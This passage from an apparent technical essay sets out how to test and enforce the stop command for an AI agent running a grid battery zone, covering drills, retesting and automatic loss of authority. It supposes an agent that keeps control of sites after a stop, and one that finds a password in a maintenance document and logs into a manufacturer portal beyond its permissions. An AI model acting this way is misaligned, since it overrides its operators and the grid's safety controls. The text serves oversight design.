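The company chose a day of moderate sunshine to limit the effect on customers, and it announced the date in advance. Both choices were reasonable for a test on people's homes, but they meant the test measured how well a prepared organisation performs on a calm day. The system has also worked in a real emergency. In November 2022, a storm cut South Australia off from the rest of the eastern grid while solar output was high, and SA Power Networks believes remote curtailment helped keep the supply stable.

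AEMO collected lessons from several states that have introduced a backstop. It advises governments to start early, because they should expect three to five years of learning by doing before the mechanism works at scale. Installers need training and support before the introduction and for years afterwards, especially in the first few months. Network companies told AEMO that gaps in the rules, including roles that nobody had formally assigned, made it harder to pay for the work and enforce compliance.

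The battery zone has one owner and 200 sites, so it should need less time than a programme covering hundreds of thousands of homes. But roles could easily go unassigned again. The certificates will expire if the owner, the agent's supplier and the grid operator each assume that one of the others renews them.

AEMO also describes a stopgap for places where remote control isn't ready. The network company deliberately raises the voltage, which makes solar inverters reduce their output or switch off. This affects customers more than remote control does, but it doesn't depend on a message reaching each home, so an internet failure would not disable it.

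### Germany's controllability check

Since February 2025, Germany's amended Energy Industry Act has required grid operators at every level to test each year whether they can control the generators and storage plants connected to their networks. The transmission operators' *Guidelines Contrabillity Check in accordance with § 12 para. 2 d EnWG* explains that each operator sends its results to the operator of the grid above it, which checks whether they are plausible. The four transmission operators then report to the regulator and the ministry by 30 November.

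In 2025 the duty covered only plants above 100 kW. From 2026 it also covers smaller plants that the grid operator can control, but it still excludes controllable consumer equipment, such as heat pumps and car chargers. According to *Digitaler Steuerbarkeitscheck* (2026), a white paper from the supplier PPC, a plant must reduce its real power to pass, and a measurement must confirm the reduction.

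The measurement is essential because many plants receive commands by one-way radio. A consultant explained in energate's *Vorbereitung für Steuertests schon jetzt sinnvoll* that the grid operator sends the signal but doesn't know at first whether the plant has acted on it. Plants with two-way telecontrol can report back. The local network company WWN wrote to owners whose plants above 100 kW it could not control by radio. WWN's *FAQ Steuerbarkeitscheck nicht erfolgreich* lists possible causes, including a defective receiver and one wrongly connected to the power supply or to the plant. Either fault can go unnoticed for years because the plant produces power normally without a working receiver.

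The first check found many such plants. In the position paper *Strom im Überfluss* (2026), the transmission operator TransnetBW writes that about a quarter of the plants that must be remotely controllable were not. The paper also prints results from all four transmission operators, which vary widely by type and size:

| Size of plant | Solar | Wind | Storage | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW to 1 MW | 60% | 73% | 20% | 57% |
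| 1 to 10 MW | 82% | 86% | 27% | 82% |
| Over 10 MW | 79% | 100% | 77% | 78% |
| All sizes | 73% | 86% | 74% | not given |

The table doesn't specify whether these percentages are shares of plants or of megawatts, but they are almost certainly shares of megawatts. If they counted plants, the storage column's total of 74 percent would require at least 94 percent of storage plants to be larger than 10 MW, which is implausible. Because small plants are more numerous and did worse, the share of plants that failed may well have been higher than a quarter. It is also unclear whether untested plants counted as failures. If they did, the results make the equipment look worse than it is.

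The most worrying figure for the battery zone is the 27 percent for storage plants between 1 and 10 MW, since each of the zone's sites is rated at 2 MW. The zone should do better than that because its sites receive a setpoint every 4 seconds, so a broken link would soon be obvious, while the German check uses a connection that a plant may rarely need. But any separate connection that the grid operator keeps for emergencies could be in the same condition as the German ones.

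### What a 75 percent response means

If only part of the commanded capacity responds, the operator has to command more:

commanded capacity = required reduction / response rate

At a response rate of 75 percent, the operator must command 400 MW of capacity (300 / 0.75) to get a reduction of 300 MW. The plants must be producing those 400 MW at the time. At the same rate, ordering the battery zone to go from 300 MW to zero would remove only 225 MW, and the operator would have to find the other 75 MW elsewhere.

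The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly. Suppose three-quarters of the plants respond, but the remaining quarter produces 40 percent of the power, perhaps because one manufacturer's large controllers have the same fault. The response rate by power is then 60 percent, and the operator needs 500 MW. If the order is meant to relieve an overloaded line, location also matters, because a plant across the country can't replace one near the line that failed to respond.

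Ordering 400 MW from the start also risks losing 100 MW more than the operator wanted, if every plant responds. A safer method is to order 300 MW, measure the reduction, and then order another 100 MW to make up the missing 75 MW. When there is no time for a second order, the operator can use recent test results to leave out the plants that failed and can count on most of the others.

None of this works for the stop command itself. If 50 of the battery zone's 200 sites keep obeying the agent, the operator can't compensate by stopping agents in other zones. Those 50 sites now supply 75 MW, and a faulty agent could make them charge at full power, drawing 100 MW instead, a change of 175 MW. The command gateway protects against this only while every site depends on it, so tests in service should confirm that every site still does.

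### Partial and full proof tests

A full proof test checks everything from the operator's button to the inverters. In the battery zone, someone presses the real button while the real agent is in control, and all 200 sites run through the 35-minute fallback. This finds most hidden faults, but the grid needs 300 MW of replacement power during the test.

A partial test checks only some of the components but is less disruptive. A tester can press the button, confirm at the inverters that the agent's setpoints no longer take effect, and reset the stop a minute later. The batteries hold their output for that minute, so the test has little effect on the rest of the grid. It covers the button, the channel, the gateway and the latch, but not the later stages of the fallback. PPC proposes a similar digital check for Germany to supplement the physical test without changing the plant's output. This check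 could easily detect a dead communication link, but not a plant that receives the command and fails to act on it.

The benefit depends on the share of faults that the partial test can find. The table uses the failure rate from the earlier calculation for a single channel, and assumes that a monthly partial test finds 70 percent of the faults and a full test finds all of them:

| Tests | Average chance that the stop fails |
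|---|---|
| Full test every six years | 6% |
| Monthly partial test, full test every six years | 1.9% |
| Full test every year | 1.0% |
| Monthly partial test, full test every year | 0.36% |

Monthly partial tests with a full test every six years leave the stop less reliable than a yearly full test alone. The 30 percent of faults that the partial test misses keep accumulating, however often staff repeat it. Without any full tests, the stop's average probability of failing when needed would be about 3 percent over the first ten years, and it would keep rising.

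Tests can also cause faults. A technician who bypasses a channel for a test may forget to remove the bypass. If this happens once in 1,000 tests and lasts until the next one, it adds an average of 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the stop fails. Testing more often doesn't change this figure, because the mistakes happen more often but are corrected sooner. A second person should check after each test that both channels are back in service.

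The two channels need separate tests. If staff always press the button with both connected, a working channel hides the failure of the other. At Salem, a manual shutdown similarly hid the failure of the automatic one three days before the accident. Staff can disconnect one channel, test the other, and swap them the following month.

Staff can also spread the fallback test over the year by testing four sites a week, which covers all 200 in 50 weeks and affects only about 6 MW at a time. But testing small groups can't show how all the sites behave together, for example whether their voltage controls start to oscillate, so the zone still needs an occasional full test.

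### Six years between tests

North American rules for automatic protection schemes allow much longer intervals. A remedial action scheme detects particular dangerous conditions on the grid and responds in a fixed way, for example by tripping a generator when a certain line fails. NERC's standard PRC-012-2 requires the companies responsible to functionally test each scheme at least once every six full calendar years. The interval is twelve years for schemes designated as limited impact, which can't cause a widespread collapse if they fail or operate by mistake.

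The companies may test a scheme in segments. If the scheme operates correctly in a real event, that counts as a test of the segments that operated. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, because the grid around it may have changed.

These intervals are poor guides to how often an agent's stop should be tested. A remedial action scheme follows fixed logic and may run unchanged for years, while an agent's supplier might release an update every month, so 72 updates could come between two tests. Testing a scheme in full can also mean tripping a large generator, which gives companies good reason to do it rarely, but a one-minute test of the battery zone's stop causes no such disruption.

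Other parts of PRC-012-2 are more useful. A company that wants to change how a scheme functions must submit the change for review before putting it into service. A battery owner could have the same duty before changing the gateway. The standard also lets a real operation count as a test, which is sensible if someone has checked the records. A real stop at 03:00 that blocked the agent at all 200 sites within 2 seconds is better evidence than a planned test on a quiet afternoon.

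The standard gives companies up to six full calendar months to produce a plan for correcting a deficiency. This may be reasonable for a scheme the grid needs, since switching it off could be worse than running it with a fault. The battery zone can run without its agent, so an agent whose stop command has failed shouldn't stay in control while its owner writes a plan.

### A day without the agent

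Even when a stop works, the operator may be unable to run the zone without the agent. Zhang and colleagues propose regular drills for the agents with the most authority, in which the company withdraws the agent and measures whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time scale. They compare these to the accident drills that grid companies already hold, but with the agent missing instead of a power line. They argue that the drills are needed because no one can tell from the agent's performance figures whether the staff have lost their skills.

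A drill that required fully manual control would fail every time in the battery zone, because nobody can match a 4-second cycle. The drill should therefore test whether people and conventional software together can take over within the fallback's 35 minutes.

The drill could run as follows:

1. A drill leader picks a day when the grid has at least 300 MW in reserve and the batteries have enough charge. The operators know that a drill will take place that month, but not when.
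2. The leader stops the agent from the other control room and starts a clock.
3. Within one minute, the operator should notice the stop and confirm that the sites no longer accept the agent's setpoints.
4. Within five minutes, the operator should be able to state the zone's output, its remaining energy and the load on nearby lines, and should have given the conventional software a suitable target.
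5. Within 35 minutes, the operator should have arranged replacement power or a new schedule that the batteries can sustain.
6. The staff then run the zone without the agent for the rest of a four-hour period.

The last step, a four-hour drill, matters because a half-hour drill tests only the handover. Over four hours, the operators also have to decide when to recharge the batteries and what to do about power the agent has already sold. The drill leader should end the drill if another plant fails or the frequency leaves its normal range. The conventional software can then run the zone under a fresh operator while the agent goes through the usual restart approval.

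If each drill involves two operators, twelve drills a year provide 24 places, enough for all 20 operators to take part once. Some drills should happen at night or with one operator alone, because testing only the best team on a weekday morning won't show how other operators perform or how the stop works on other shifts. At the earlier figure of €1,000 for each hour without the agent, twelve four-hour drills would cost €48,000 a year, plus staff time.

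This drill doesn't test whether operators recognise a dangerous agent, because the leader gives the stop command. That skill should be tested in the simulator, since making an agent misbehave with 400 MW of real batteries would be reckless. Each operator could have two simulated shifts a year in which the agent may or may not develop a fault. Some shifts should contain only an unusual but correct action, so that operators don't learn to press the button at the first surprise. Operators should also use the simulator to practise a simultaneous stop in ten zones, which would be too disruptive on the grid.

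### A schedule for the battery zone

The tests could follow this schedule. The limits come from the acceptance tests, so a decline is easy to see.

| Test | How often | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of certificates, clocks and software versions | Daily | No certificate has less than 60 days left, clocks agree, and every version is on the approved list |
| Fallback at four sites | Weekly | Each site completes the sequence without a message from the gateway |
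| One-minute stop, alternating the channel and the control room | Monthly | No agent setpoint takes effect more than 1.9 seconds after the press |
| Drill without the agent | Monthly | The operator has a safe target in place within 5 minutes and a sustainable plan within 35 |
| Simulated faults | Twice a year for each operator | The operator stops a faulty agent within 60 seconds and leaves a correct one running |
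| Full stop of the zone | Yearly | The agent has no control at any site, and total output stays within 5 MW of the expected level throughout the fallback |

Twelve successful monthly stops are too few to prove high reliability, because they show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is at least about 78 percent. The monthly tests are meant to detect changes since the acceptance tests, so staff should record how long each stop takes as well as whether it passes. Times of 1.2, 1.4 and then 1.7 seconds would show that something is slowing the stop down, even if it passed all three tests.

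### Retesting after a change

A change should trigger a test immediately, without waiting for the next date in the schedule. What needs testing depends on what changed:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or changes to the agent's memory | Simulated faults, the rate of false alarms and a one-minute stop |
| New tool, password or connection for the agent | Every route by which the agent could reach a battery |
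| Gateway software | The full set of 299 stop trials, first in the laboratory |
| Site controller or its software | Stop, expired setpoints and fallback at the affected sites |
| Network route or firewall | Both channels, with the link full of alarms |
| Another agent in the zone | One stop command that ends the authority of both |

A company has good reason to retest the stop after changing an agent's model, even if the gateway stays the same, because the new model may fail in ways that the operators don't recognise, or find a connection that the old one never tried. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company should authorise what an agent's tools can do in combination, not just each tool on its own, as engineers recalculate relay settings after changing a circuit. For example, neither a document reader nor a web browser can command a battery on its own, but an agent with both could find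 a password in a maintenance document and log in to the battery manufacturer's portal.

The rule that every change of memory requires revalidation is harder to follow, because an agent that remembers each day's work changes every day and nobody can repeat the tests that often. The battery owner could freeze the agent's long-term memory while it is in service and update it once a month, just before the monthly stop test. The agent would adapt more slowly, but staff would know which version they had tested.

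The supplier may also change a rented model without telling the utility. The contract should require notice of changes, and the gateway could refuse permission to any version not on the approved list, if it can verify the version independently of the agent. When an urgent security update can't wait for a full retest, the conventional software can run the zone while staff install and test the update.

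### When a test fails

A failed test should automatically reduce the agent's authority. If the company has to hold a meeting first, people who depend on the income the agent earns will have time to argue that the failure was a fluke. An overdue test should count as failed, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a bad result is to postpone the test.

The size of the reduction should match the failure:

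- If the agent still has control at any site after the stop, it loses all its authority.
- If one of the two channels has failed, the agent may continue for up to 24 hours at a tenth of its normal rate limit. With the earlier figures, the chance of a failed stop is about nine times higher on one channel, so a day in this state carries roughly the risk of nine normal days.
- If a site doesn't follow the fallback sequence, that site leaves the agent's zone until someone has repaired it.
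- If an operator fails a drill, that operator needs more practice before supervising the agent alone. If several fail, the agent loses authority over part of the zone.

Some reductions can be calculated directly from the time limit. Suppose operators in the simulator now take 120 seconds to stop a faulty agent instead of 60, and the stop path takes another 2 seconds. If other plants can make up for 150 MW, the output may change by no more than 150 / 122, or about 1.2 MW per second. The gateway's rate limit should then fall from 2 to 1.2 MW per second until the operators get faster or a better alarm warns them earlier.

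Germany's experience supports making the consequences automatic. TransnetBW argues in *Strom im Überfluss* that the law's last-resort penalties need consistent enforcement, because otherwise many plants will not comply. The grid operator in the battery zone can reduce the agent's authority at the gateway on the same day, without needing a fine. The battery owner then has a financial reason to repair the fault quickly.

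But the same incentive may tempt the owner to make tests easier or leave out failures, so the grid operator should choose the time of each test and keep the recordings. Lifting the reduction requires a successful repeat of the failed test and the shift supervisor's approval. As after a real stop, the agent shouldn't regain full authority until someone has found the cause of the failure, because a stop command with an intermittent fault can pass a test by chance.
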